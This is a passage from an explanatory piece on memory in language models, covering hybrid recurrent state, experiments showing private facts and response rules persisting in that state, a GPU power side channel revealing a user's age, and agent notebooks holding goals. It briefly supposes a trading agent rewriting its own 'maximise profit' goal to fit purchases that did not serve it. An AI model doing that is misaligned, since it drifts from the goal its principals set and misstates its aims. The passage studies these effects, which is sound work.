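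Unlike attention, the update lets a block build directly on its own earlier state, so one block could follow the cup game for any number of swaps. If k points from one cup to the other, setting β to 2 and v to zero swaps their contents. But the original design keeps β between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 would replace both contents with their average. Whether a hybrid can solve such tasks therefore depends on design details such as the range allowed for β.

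Because the state has a fixed size, each number in it mixes information from many tokens, and new text can blur or overwrite old information. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which short phrases erased information from models based on Mamba, another recurrent design.

Their experiments show that the recurrent state can hold information through unrelated text. They gave models private facts and rules for how to respond, then continued with a conversation about public topics. A classifier fitted before that conversation could still infer the private information from the state afterwards. Removing a fact from the prompt therefore doesn't remove it from the state if the service keeps using that state.

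To test whether the models used this information, Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations with the same public text but different response rules. Before the next question, they replaced one conversation's recurrent state with the other's and left the KV cache unchanged. The swap changed the gap between the scores for the two rules' answers, even though attention could still read the original conversation. Fu and colleagues also cite a similar swap experiment in which the recurrent part governed the model's language and persona.

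The state is hidden from the user, but not perfectly. In one test, Fu and colleagues could infer a person's age from the power consumption of a shared graphics processor while the model answered public questions. They used an ordinary account with no access to the conversation or the state.

### A place for a goal

The recurrent state has come closest of these additions to producing a persistent goal-state. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a response rule, which is a small goal, lasted through unrelated conversation and influenced a later decision without any change to the text. But the rule came from the prompt, and the evidence was a change in scores, which is weaker than seeing a model carry out a plan over many steps.

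A notebook can hold a goal more obviously, since it has a section for goals and plans. The trading agent's notebook could include "maximise profit" on every turn, close to the latest message, where the model is more likely to attend to it. But the agent also writes the notebook, so after a series of purchases that don't fit the goal, it might rewrite the goal to match them. Software could prevent this by making the entry read-only, which would turn it into another system prompt.

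The sealed number in Commit-Score-Reveal gives the game a fixed secret, but it can't be the model's goal because the model can't read it.

None of these designs adds a part that examines the model's own processing. The number α in a hybrid's update comes closest to control, since it determines how much the model forgets, but it needn't represent anything about how the model is thinking. Keeping the model's written reasoning helps self-monitoring more in practice. If a model writes that it doubts one of its steps, the remark enters the network at block 1, and the model can act on it many turns later. But for the remark to be accurate, the model would need some access to its own uncertainty when writing it, which storage doesn't provide.
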